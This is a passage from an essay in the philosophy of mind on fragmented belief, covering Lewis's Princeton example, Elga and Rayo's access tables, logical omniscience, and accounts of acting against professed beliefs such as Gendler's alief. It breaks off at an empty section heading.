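# Fragmented belief: does inconsistent behaviour require separate stores in the mind?

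## Why one person can seem to believe incompatible things

Fragmentation of belief is the hypothesis that different bodies of information, which may contradict each other, guide the same person in different situations. The idea entered the philosophy of mind in the early 1980s. Philosophers use it to explain the familiar case of someone who knows something well in one setting and acts as if they had never heard of it in another.

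The standard example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), which describes his own former beliefs about Princeton, New Jersey, where he taught. He used to think that the railway ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. If the railway is within 20 degrees of north–south and the street is within 20 degrees of east–west, they are at least 50 degrees apart.

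Lewis reported the beliefs and said little about what he did because of them. Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), supplied a pattern of behaviour that would fit:

- On the train, when someone asks which way is north, Lewis points along the tracks.
- On Nassau Street, when someone asks the same thing, he points across the street, at right angles to it.
- In either place he says that the other line runs parallel to the one he is on, and to get from one to the other he sets off at right angles.

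No consistent map predicts everything he says and does. A map with both the railway and Nassau Street running north–south predicts his answer on the train and how he walks, but wrongly predicts that on Nassau Street he would point along the street for north. If both lines run east–west, the map predicts his answer on the street but not his answer on the train. If the railway runs north–south and the street east–west, the map predicts both answers but not how he walks, because the lines are then perpendicular and he would follow the street to reach the railway.

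One could instead drop consistency and credit Lewis with a single map that contains all three beliefs. Egan replies that Lewis does not act like a man who thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible, which seems right to me on the facts of the case.

He acts sensibly in both places, following a different consistent map in each, rather than giving up or picking directions at random. It is also unclear what acting on an impossible map would look like. According to Egan, the trouble comes from using one body of belief to explain everything, and letting that body contain contradictions does not help.

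Christopher Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, objected that explaining a similar case as a change of mind makes ordinary people peculiarly indecisive. If Lewis just changed his mind between the station and the street, he would have to revise his view of Princeton whenever he boarded a train and revise it back when he got off, with no new evidence either time.

### Acting on beliefs and desires

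The difficulty matters because philosophers, and most other people, explain actions by beliefs and desires. On the standard view, a person does what would tend to get them what they want if their beliefs were true, so a belief explains an action only in combination with a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think it will keep the rain off and they want to stay dry.

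Decision theorists quantify this using credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. For example, a woman's credence in rain might be 0.3. She would lose 10 units of whatever she cares about if she got soaked, and she loses 2 by carrying an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so she takes it.

We also reason from behaviour to belief. When a neighbour boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, we conclude that she thinks a hurricane may be coming. This is a belief attribution, a statement that someone believes something, and we use such statements to explain or predict what people do. Lewis's behaviour makes this difficult because different parts of it support attributing to him beliefs about Princeton that cannot all be true.

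Most formal work uses unified models, which explain all of a person's behaviour at a given time by a single set of beliefs. This makes inconsistent behaviour harder to explain than it would be if each explanation could use a different set.

One such model represents the person by a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. The set contains the worlds the person has not ruled out, and the person believes a proposition when it is true in all of them. Suppose that in every world in the set, the power is out, and if the power is out, the computer is dead. Then the computer is dead in every world in the set, so the person believes that it is dead without having to infer it. Logicians describe belief in such a model as closed under consequence, which means that a person believes everything that follows from what they believe.

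Two further results are harder to live with:

- Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so everyone believes all of them, including the truth about the twelfth digit of pi. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.
- No possible world makes Lewis's three beliefs true together, so the set that represents him would be empty. Anything at all holds trivially in every member of an empty set, and the model therefore has him believing everything.

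Replacing the set with a credence function, which assigns degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability, softens this only a little. Someone who is certain of P, and certain that Q is true if P is, must still be certain of Q. If their credence in each premise is 0.95, their credence in Q must be at least 0.9. Credences in three propositions that cannot all be true add up to at most 2, so if Lewis was equally confident of all three, he was at most two-thirds confident of each, which is low for beliefs he used to find his way around town.

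People often violate closure. Egan describes a friend from graduate school who was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power to the house went out. The friend decided to go upstairs and check email on the computer, and was embarrassed afterwards. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house. A unified model on which the friend believed the computer would work explains the trip upstairs but not the embarrassment. If the model instead says the friend believed the computer would not work, it explains the embarrassment but not the trip. The trip was a deliberate errand, which is just the sort of thing that beliefs and desires are supposed to explain, and this counts against a theorist who responds by denying that belief guided it.

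Unified models are idealisations that work well for many purposes, and Egan does not suggest they are useless. The complaint is that they leave out a common kind of failure, in which a person has the information but does not use it.

### Dispositions, representations and levels of description

What it takes to "have the information" depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

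Dispositionalism is the view that believing something consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. A disposition can be present even when it isn't being exercised. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and a woman who runs a six-minute mile can be truly described that way while she is asleep.

Others start from representations, internal states that stand for things being a certain way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and forgets about the subject for days, until a video about molluscs reminds Kai of the fact and Kai tells their daughter. It is natural to think that something with that content stayed in Kai's memory and later helped cause the remark. According to representationalism, a person believes something only if they have an internal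 representation with that content that plays the right causal role.

The two views differ on an imaginary visitor, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every respect like his neighbours. A dispositionalist can say from his behaviour alone that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, but a representationalist also has to know something about what goes on inside him.

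What happens in the mind depends partly on its cognitive architecture, the lasting organisation of its stores and processes, described by function rather than brain anatomy. An everyday sign of this architecture is how quickly people forget an unfamiliar phone number. Cherniak, drawing on the psychology of his day, put the capacity of short-term memory at about six meaningful items, which last less than half a minute unless the person repeats them. The limit stays roughly the same whatever the items are about, and wanting to remember more does not raise it.

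Philosophers also distinguish the personal level, which describes what a whole person believes, wants and does, from the subpersonal level, which describes how their parts work. "Kai remembered a fact about snails and wanted to share it" is a personal-level description. "A retrieval process copied an item from long-term into short-term memory" is a subpersonal one. Both may be true of the same moment, but only Kai wants to share the fact. Lewis's pointing and walking belong to the personal level. Whether his mind contained two stores of information about Princeton is a subpersonal question, which the description of his behaviour does not settle.

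### Where the idea of divided belief came from

Lewis was arguing about logic, not describing memory. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a person who believes both A and not-A seems to be committed to everything. Relevance logicians proposed a stricter kind of implication, partly to avoid this result. They could point out that encyclopedias, databases and people's beliefs often contain contradictions without containing every absurdity.

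Lewis accepted the observation but rejected the remedy. On his account, a sentence is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment of them. He was inclined to apply classical logic without restriction inside a fragment. His belief about the railway belonged to one fragment and his belief about the street to another, while both fragments included his belief that the two were parallel. Each of the three was therefore true according to his beliefs. Their conjunction was not, because no fragment contained it, so nothing absurd followed from it. This means a person can believe two things without believing both together, which sounds odd in the abstract but fits the Princeton case rather well. When the fragments came together, Lewis's beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

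For this purpose, Lewis did not need to know what kept the fragments apart. He left open whether the cause lies in how a person's beliefs are stored or in how the person uses them, and much of the later disagreement is about which it is.

Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher who models belief with possible worlds, used fragments to defend that model against the problem of logical omniscience. If a single set of worlds represents all of a person's beliefs, the person must believe everything that follows from them. Dividing the beliefs among several sets avoids this, because a person may believe P in one fragment and "if P then Q" in another without believing Q in either. But fragments can't explain mathematical ignorance, since a mathematical truth holds in every world and so in every fragment. Stalnaker therefore treats mathematical ignorance separately, as ignorance about words.

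Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives an easy case of ignorance about words. A man walking around in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature, because he doesn't know the Fahrenheit scale. Schwarz thinks that many cases are not like this. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two, and someone then explains the sequence. None of the steps is new to the player, who already knew how every piece could move but lacked access to the conclusion.

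Schwarz finds fragments more promising than the alternatives, but crude. People can often put two or three relevant facts together but fail with seven or eight. We could model this with overlapping fragments, one for each trio of facts. But eight facts make 56 trios, and that many fragments do little more than list which combinations the person can manage. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* goes further and argues that Stalnaker's strategy fails even if we grant him everything except an extreme version of fragmentation.

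Cherniak came to the idea of divided belief by thinking about memory, and of the three he made the most definite claim about how the mind works. He thought that actual belief systems do not fit the web model he found in W. V. Quine, in which all of a person's beliefs form one connected system and a change in one brings about whatever other changes consistency requires. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there, but they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak thought this was because they had filed the fact about moulds under laboratory nuisances and the fact about clear spots under microbiological theory.

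His other example is a man called Smith, who holds a lit match near the opening of a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline, and he is not suicidal. But he is looking for light, so he thinks of the match as a source of light and not as a source of ignition.

Cherniak argued that a mind with human limits needs some such arrangement. Only the few beliefs active in short-term memory can serve as premises or guide a decision, so a person must recall relevant beliefs at the right time to act at all sensibly. Long-term memory holds too much to search completely before the chance to act has gone, so recall has to search only part of it. A partial search does better than chance only if memory groups related items together. But people then miss connections between one group and another, which is why Cherniak wrote that "global rationality requires some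 local irrationality".

This is a good argument that limited minds need some organisation by subject, but a weaker argument for any particular set of compartments. Cherniak did not claim that the human arrangement is the best one. His compartments are also a matter of degree. Two beliefs are in different compartments if they tend not to come to mind together, which is a considerably weaker claim than that the mind stores them separately.

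### Attribution and storage

Two questions are easily confused here. The first, about attribution, is whether describing truly what someone like Lewis believes, or explaining what he does, requires us to say what he believes relative to a task or context. "On the train, Lewis takes Nassau Street to run north–south" is an indexed attribution of this kind. The second, about storage, is whether, if we do need indexed attributions, each context must correspond to an architectural fragment, a store of information that mental processes can reach and revise independently of other stores.

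A philosopher can reject the indexed attribution and say that Lewis had one settled belief about Princeton and that some of his pointing was habit. Another can accept indexed attributions but reject separate stores. Schwarz compares the mind to a database that holds information in various formats. Even in a single database, a search may fail because converting one format into another is too hard, or because part of the database is poorly indexed. He would like a model of imperfect access that avoids commitments about cognitive architecture, though he is not sure that anyone can build one. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo also make no claim about stores in their access tables, which pair each situation calling for a choice or an answer with the information a person can use in it.

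Sara Aronowitz (2023), reviewing the essay collection *The Fragmented Mind* in the *Philosophical Review*, found a similar split among its contributors. Her example of a divided belief is someone who knows, when the subject is biology, that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but takes them for a vegetable when reading a menu. The dispositionalists, among whom she counts Elga and Rayo, hold that having fragments is simply being disposed to act in a pattern best explained by more than one set of beliefs. The representationalists, such as Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum, hold that a fragment is a psychologically real thing.

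Which questions about fragments make sense depends on which definition is used. Suppose a student sees a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class and stores what it shows apart from everything else they know about pastry. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can ask when that new fragment formed and what caused it, and they can say that it exists even if nothing in it contradicts the student's other beliefs. On the dispositionalist definition, there is no new fragment until explaining the student's behaviour requires more than one set of beliefs. A dispositionalist's fragments are also coherent by definition, while a representationalist has to find out whether a given fragment is coherent. But dispositionalists have to say what stops them from positing a new fragment for every quirk of behaviour. Representationalists need no such rule, because on their view the number of fragments is a fact about the person's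 mind.

Aronowitz concludes that the two sides use the same language and examples to talk about different levels. One side is describing incoherence in a whole person, and the other is describing incoherence between real representations. If she is right, they disagree less than they seem to. A dispositionalist who says that Lewis was fragmented leaves open whether he had two stores.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) point out in *The Fragmentation of Belief* that anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information will eventually have to say how that storage is structured. A dispositionalist can agree, but still hold that we can truly say, without knowing the structure, that Lewis believed on the train that Nassau Street ran north–south.

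## Describing belief relative to a task

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with telephone directories. In the early 1980s, before anyone could look up a number online, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which contain the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sort them by number. A hacker who wanted to trick information out of the person at a certain number would look up the number, find the name, and use the name to win that person's confidence. With an ordinary phone book he would have had to read through hundreds of pages. The two books hold exactly the same information and differ only in which questions a reader can answer quickly. Information is "accessible" for a purpose, in Elga and Rayo's sense, if it is immediately available for that purpose. (False information counts too.)

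People can often recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. Jack has a neighbour he seldom sees, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it but can't recall it. He could direct a letter addressed to her to the right apartment, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

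Their other opening example is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". The answer is "dreamt". Anyone fluent in English already knew this word and how to spell it, and might have said "I knew that already" if a friend had announced the answer, so it is odd that the puzzle takes any effort. Elga and Rayo suggest that the solver had the information all along, and that it has now become accessible for the new purpose of answering this question.

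### Jack's access table

An access table has a row for each elicitation condition, meaning a situation that calls for a choice or an answer. In the first row of Jack's table, someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment number. He can answer when the name is Beatrice Ogden, so this row contains the information that she is the person in 23-H. In the next row, someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name. He can't answer, so this row contains no relevant information. A complete table would also include every other situation in which Jack has to choose something.

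We need a decision rule to get predictions from a table. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put a credence function on each row and hold that a person in condition *c* should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the credence function on row *c*. Utility measures how much the person values an outcome. If the table has only one row, this is the rule of standard decision theory.

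Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 to Jack, a wrong answer −2, and silence 0. Suppose also that when he hears the name, his credence in the right number is 0.95, but that forty names seem equally likely to him when he hears the number, so his credence in the right name is 1/40.

| Elicitation condition | Relevant information on the row | Credence in the right answer | Expected utility of answering | Choice |
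|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears a name, has to give the number | Beatrice Ogden is the person in 23-H | 0.95 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4 | Answers |
| Hears a number, has to give the name | None | 1/40 | 1/40 × 10 − 39/40 × 2 = −1.7 | Stays silent |

No single credence function yields both choices. Both right answers depend on the same proposition, that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden. If Jack has one credence *p* in that proposition, giving the right answer has an expected utility of 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 2, whichever question he hears. This is positive only when *p* is greater than 1/6, so he should give the right answer to both questions above that value and to neither below it. At exactly 1/6, answering and silence are equally good in both conditions, which doesn't explain why he reliably answers one question and reliably fails at the other.

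One could keep Jack's credence at 0.95 and say that he cares more about getting names right. But he would then have to count a wrong name as a loss of more than 190, compared with 2 for a wrong number, for silence to be the better choice. This explanation also wouldn't account for his scratching his head, since he would have no need to do so if he kept quiet for that reason.

### What a table implies about belief

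The 1/40 on Jack's second row does not mean that he doubts Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. Beliefs can't be read straight off the rows. Under a rule like the one in Lewis's account of fragments, someone believes whatever is accessible to them on at least one row. Elga and Rayo reject this rule because of cases like that of a crossword solver who can't complete "MT". When she sees the word "dreamt", she assigns a high probability to its being an English word with that spelling. On the row for the unsolved puzzle that probability is low, so the probability of its negation is high. If one row were enough, she would be confident both that "dreamt" is such a word and that it isn't. Requiring every row to agree would also fail, because she would then not count as confident that it is a word, and she plainly is.

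Elga and Rayo instead connect belief to the table as a whole, drawing on Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief. We may say that someone believes there is beer in the fridge if their table predicts enough of the typical dispositions, such as looking there when they want a beer. What counts as enough is vague, and they concede that the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for any simple principle.

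The rows of an access table matter most when a person's dispositions conflict. Imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups but confidently describes a fat, beardless face to a sketch artist. Saying that she is confused about the beard, or that she believes both that the man had one and that he didn't, would not distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones. An access table distinguishes them because it records which information each witness has available for each task.

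Egan makes a similar point using the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas. A list of the maps in the atlas leaves out which map the person uses, and when. Specifying the situation is not always enough either. Egan borrows from Stalnaker the case of Ron, a shrewd chess player who is terrible at explaining strategy. Ron can play expert chess in a common room while giving sincere but awful advice to the people at the next board. His moves and his advice need different rows, even though he plays and advises at the same time and in the same place.

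This also happens in real cases. A patient known as D.F., who had a severe disorder of visual recognition, was very poor at describing or demonstrating the angle of a slot, yet could post a card into the same slot without error. Elga and Rayo would list the angle in the row for posting the card but not in the row for showing the angle.

### Is the indexing necessary?

Relativising what someone believes to a condition is a significant change to the ordinary notion of belief, and one might hope to avoid it. Elga and Rayo argue that this can't be done. They ask us to describe Jack's mental state in a way that settles which of these sentences he can complete:

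- The person in apartment ___ is named "Beatrice Ogden".
- The person in apartment 23-H is named "___".

On the ordinary notion of belief, Jack either believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden or he doesn't. If he does, and believing it is enough to fill in the blanks, he should be able to complete both sentences; if he doesn't, he should be able to complete neither. But he can complete only the first.

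A defender of ordinary belief might reply that Jack's beliefs change when someone asks him a question. Before anyone asks, he has no belief about 23-H, and the first sentence makes him form one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack's earlier state made the belief come so quickly and easily. If nothing did, then a person's mental state need not reflect their memories, which is hard to accept. The defender can say instead that Jack had a memory all along, which becomes a belief only when he recalls it. But then a description of his mind has to include which memories he can recall in which conditions, so the same relativity now applies to memory.

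Another reply is that Jack believes the proposition when it is presented in one way but not in another. Philosophers use these ways, called modes of presentation, to explain how someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote a book without believing that Samuel Clemens did. Elga and Rayo accept this reply because they see it as a version of their own view. A proposition paired with a mode of presentation works like a proposition paired with a condition in which the person can access it. The index now belongs to what Jack believes instead of to his believing it, but they don't think this difference matters.

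This argument seems to succeed, partly because so little is needed to count as indexing. Almost any theory that predicts which blank Jack can fill will include the difference between the blanks somewhere, and Elga and Rayo count any such inclusion as indexing. They conclude only that it is hard to see how anyone could avoid indexing altogether. Someone who thinks that beliefs hold without qualification and that only recall depends on the situation can accept this.

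The argument doesn't imply separate stores either. Elga and Rayo compare their neutrality about stores with ordinary decision theory, in which we can say that someone has a credence of 1/3 in rain tomorrow without assuming that their head contains a sentence with the number 1/3 attached. The information on a row need not exist in explicit form before the person uses it. They cite the logician Rohit Parikh's comparison with a customer who wants a book quickly and may not care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. They add that neutrality lets us attribute the same information to creatures with very different minds.

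Elga and Rayo also leave open how to interpret a table. On a realist reading, there is an objective fact about which table represents Jack's state of mind, and a theorist tries to discover it by interpreting his behaviour as a whole. On a modelling reading, the theorist makes no claim about which table Jack really has, and judges a table by how useful it is. On either reading, the theorist has to decide how finely to divide the conditions, and Elga and Rayo look for a balance between covering the person's behaviour and describing it systematically. The choice of reading affects whether indexed attributions are true. If the realist is right, "asked for the number, Jack has the information that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" can be simply true of Jack, whereas a modeller need only claim that it is a good way to predict his behaviour.

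### Questions that help with the answer

Some of the variation in what people can do may come from the situation rather than the person. Egan describes a woman called Lucille who has seen *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know when someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child, but if they ask whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Lucille recognises the name but can't recall it. Egan says this is puzzling because the two questions require exactly the same information.

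Aronowitz thinks this is wrong. The second question includes a name, so Lucille has to supply less herself. She could guess the answer more easily, and someone who knew only that the name began with an A could correctly reject Gretl. If that is what happens, the difference between her responses is a sensible reaction to what the questioner has told her, and we should expect the same difference in many other people.

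Some more invented numbers show how large this effect could be with a single credence function. Suppose Lucille has a credence of 0.1 in each of ten names. She also thinks that people who ask "Was it so-and-so?" name the right child half the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine names at random. When she hears "Gretl", the ordinary rule for updating on new evidence raises her credence in Gretl from 0.1 to 0.5, a big change that involves no fragmentation.

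But by the same reasoning, the question "Was it Marta?" would have raised her credence in Marta to 0.5. So we can test the explanation by asking about wrong names. If Lucille says yes to whichever name she hears, she is getting the name from the question. If she accepts Gretl and firmly rejects Marta, she must already have some information about the name. She might have only a scrap, such as the first letter, and then she should have trouble with "Was it Greta?" If she rejects that as well, it is hard to say what she was missing, apart from the ability to produce the name unaided.

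The objection has less force against Egan's other main case, in which a friend went upstairs to check email during a power cut. Nobody asked the friend a question that left out the fact that computers need electricity. Seeing the dead computer did remind the friend of that fact, but their embarrassment makes sense only if they already knew it. Jack's case is somewhere between the two. He learns from hearing the name "Beatrice Ogden" that there is such a person, but he has to supply the link between her and 23-H himself.

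Aronowitz's broader complaint about access tables seems right. Suppose one person finds it easier to answer a question when it contains more information, and another when spinning in a circle. A table represents both in the same way, since each has information in one condition that they lack in the other. But the first person is learning from the question, while spinning only changes the second person's frame of mind. A table also presents the variation as a feature of the individual, even when anyone in the same circumstances would vary in the same way. So an indexed attribution can be true without giving any reason to look for a division in the person's mind, because the index may reflect what the environment supplied.

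The power cut raises a different problem, with the decision rule. Going upstairs was best relative to the information the friend was using at the time, so it satisfies the rule. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, imagines continuing to work on his comments because it has slipped his mind that he promised to pick the children up from school. His choice is the best one given the information he is using. But he should also be using the information about his promise, and the rule gives no grounds for criticising him for failing to do so.

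### Logic and mathematics

Elga and Rayo also want access tables to solve a problem in decision theory. In their example, Professor Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so Watson should already be certain of the answer. On that theory, reading the note would waste the slight effort it takes.

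We might respond by allowing credences to break the laws of probability, but some violations are unreasonable even for ordinary people. Someone who understands the word "and" shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. We would like to require Watson's credences to respect the obvious logical connections but not the others.

A single credence function can't respect every obvious entailment while violating unobvious ones that are built from obvious steps. Suppose that A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If Watson respects each step, his credence never falls from one claim to the next, so it must be at least as high in Aₙ as in A₁. Yet the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ can be far from obvious, as it often is in a long proof.

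Elga and Rayo therefore distribute the logical information over the rows. Each row only has to reflect the obvious connections among the sentences the person is attending to in that condition. The credence functions remain coherent, but a row may lack information about how words such as "and" and "not" work. There are possible worlds in which people use those words differently, so Watson can doubt a sentence that is a logical truth by leaving such worlds open. This is Stalnaker's idea that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about words. It lets Elga and Rayo describe the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood his own system well but didn't notice that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it. On their account, each obvious inference was available to Frege on some row, but no row contained all of them.

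The same model also describes how someone thinks something through. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence about the weather is true. The bet looks attractive as long as Watson's credence in the sentence is above 1/20. But the sentence can't be true, because one half amounts to "it is sunny" and the other to "it is windy and not sunny". As Watson attends to one part after another, he updates each row of his table with what he has just noticed, until every row gives the sentence a probability of 0 and he declines the bet. The decision to keep thinking can follow the rule too, because going on to another part of the sentence is one of Watson's options and has its own expected utility.

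This standard of competence is less demanding than logical omniscience, but it is still high. Egan remarks that everybody he knows would fail it, including some logically sophisticated people. He also sees no need for each new insight to reach every row, since Watson only needs it on the row that guides the bet. Elga and Rayo show how demanding the standard is with an example from Sinan Dogramaci. A poker player is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck. Her credence is 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. If she is attending to the first two possibilities, the standard requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52 already. We wouldn't normally call her irrational for not having done the sum, and Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simplified model.

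Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang raise a more serious objection in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (2023). Suppose that one row contains a few premises and a general rule of inference, such as the rule that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, "B" is true. In every world that is possible according to that row, the premises are true and the rule holds. So whatever can be derived from the premises by the rule is also true in every such world, however long the proof. The person may no longer be omniscient overall, but they are omniscient about everything they could derive from what is on that row.

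One way to avoid the problem is to deny that the premises and the rule ever occur on the same row. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and think it gives up too much. On this view, someone could have both "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" on one row, and we would still have no reason to expect them to conclude that Rome has many fountains.

Another way to avoid the result is to say that people know only particular instances of a rule. The formal model in effect does this, since it guarantees only that "and", "or" and "not" behave normally in combinations of the sentences the person is attending to. But first-year logic students learn the general rule. Elga and Rayo could reply that knowing a rule, like believing anything else, is a fact about the whole table, so no single row has to contain it. That reply is consistent, but not very plausible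 for a student who has just written the rule at the top of the page and is using it to do the exercise.

Chess presents the same difficulty without any symbols. In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, a 2004 blog post, Schwarz imagines playing badly. He knows the rules and the position of the pieces, which together imply that one move is better than another, but he makes the worse move. If fragmentation explains this, whatever guided his choice lacked either the rules or the position. Yet he was using both. A reader replied that a bad player can't see as many moves ahead. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain the mistake by fragments. Schwarz answered that anyone who explains every such failure by fragments still has to say that the player didn't put the rules and the position together.

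In a later example, Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, or 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is always divisible by 3, only *a* + *b* matters. According to Schwarz, his daughter already knew each thing he told her, even when we take it as information about symbols. To explain this by fragmentation, we would have to put very elementary facts in separate fragments. Schwarz had objected in the 2004 post that if every calculation joined two fragments, our beliefs would be "almost infinitely fragmented".

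Andrea Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, offers a different explanation of these failures. He describes a machine that receives two logical formulas and tries to turn the first into the second by applying a rule. If it succeeds within a time limit, it reports that the first entails the second. The machine may have enough time to get from formula 1 to formula 2, and from 2 to 3, but not from 1 to 3. Ordinary reasoners behave this way too, and Stalnaker accepts that some failures of access come from limits on computation rather than from fragments. An access table could match the machine's record by giving each pair of formulas its own row, but the time limit explains why the machine fails on the longer proof and predicts that it would succeed with more time. That explanation depends on the machine's internal workings but doesn't require a second store of information.

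## Competing accounts of people who act against what they sincerely say

Jack couldn't produce his neighbour's name, and the friend in the power cut forgot for a minute that computers need electricity. Other mismatches between what people say and what they do last for years, and a reminder doesn't correct them. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equality compelling. She argues for it sincerely and often. But on the first day of each term, the students who look brighter to her are never black. An insightful comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her black students make such comments just as often. The bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs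 more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent.

Juliet may know all this about herself. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton changed as soon as he put them together, but Juliet can notice her conflict every day and still grade the same way. An account of her therefore has to explain both what she believes and why noticing the conflict has so little effect on her grading.

### Siding with what she says

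Perhaps Juliet believes what she says. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, calls this view intellectualism. It holds that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen, for example, defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, whether or not one is willing to act on it. If so, Juliet's surprise and grading must come from something other than belief, such as habit.

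If this is right, Juliet can find out what she believes just by considering the question. A colleague who shows her a pattern in the grades she gives teaches her about her habits, not her beliefs. If she is reasonable, new research that pointed to a difference between groups should weaken her belief. More evidence of equality would not correct any belief of hers, because she already accepts the conclusion.

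Aaron Zimmerman supports the view by pointing to how we treat people in such cases. When someone absent-mindedly carries rubbish to where the bin used to be, we don't call them ignorant or try to argue them out of a mistake. Schwitzgebel agrees, but points out that we do criticise Juliet for what she assumes about black students, and we wouldn't praise her for deep egalitarian convictions. If one black student asked another whether to take Juliet's class, "she believes in equality" would be poor advice. An intellectualist can consistently answer that the student should have asked about Juliet's habits, but this makes belief much less useful for predicting what people do.

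### Alief

Tamar Szabó Gendler offers a more definite account of where such reactions come from. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They wouldn't step onto it unless they were sure it would hold them, but some hesitate and cling to the sides. Gendler says they *alieve* something different. An alief is a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act by association, so that something in the surroundings or the person's own thoughts sets off all three. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a drop, fear, and an urge to retreat.

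Forgetting doesn't explain these cases. Gendler once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend at a conference. While telling the friend how helpful the cash was, since she didn't have her wallet, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put it in. The hesitation also isn't a superstition that people drop when it becomes inconvenient. The philosopher H. H. Price noticed that a man who avoids walking under ladders will go straight under one if he is about to miss a train. But Gendler thinks she would hesitate on a glass bridge even if her child were in danger on the other side.

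On this account, Juliet believes in equality but has aliefs that conflict with it. Reflection will confirm her belief without changing her aliefs. Gendler thinks that a person whose aliefs conflict with her beliefs fails to be coherent, in a way that a person who merely imagines something false does not, so Juliet has a reason to retrain herself when someone shows her the mismatch. New arguments should change her beliefs, but she can change her aliefs only through new habits and associations.

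Schwitzgebel thinks this contrast is overdrawn. Habits can respond to evidence quickly. A person who starts using a different car park, for example, may immediately turn the right way out of the office without thinking. He also cites a 2009 study in which Ashby Plant and colleagues reported a dramatic fall in implicit prejudice among people with long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. But Juliet's sincere opinions may respond slowly, because they are bound up with her politics. Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would change their minds very slowly if good evidence against equality emerged. *Why Alief is Not a Legitimate Psychological Category* (2011) makes the related complaint that Gendler wrongly ties belief to a norm of rationality. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of her examples.

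Gendler's defenders can still point to the Skywalk, where visitors tremble however much engineering data they are given. Schwitzgebel grants that a man who trembles on a glass floor believes it will hold him, because the trembling is a narrow and excusable exception to how he otherwise behaves. Juliet's exceptions are much broader and include judgements, such as that an applicant is less capable or an essay is weaker, from which she may draw further conclusions. Alief seems a good account of vertigo but a weaker one of Juliet's behaviour. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, also treats cases differently, explaining some conflicts by alief and others by contradictory beliefs.

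### Siding with what she does

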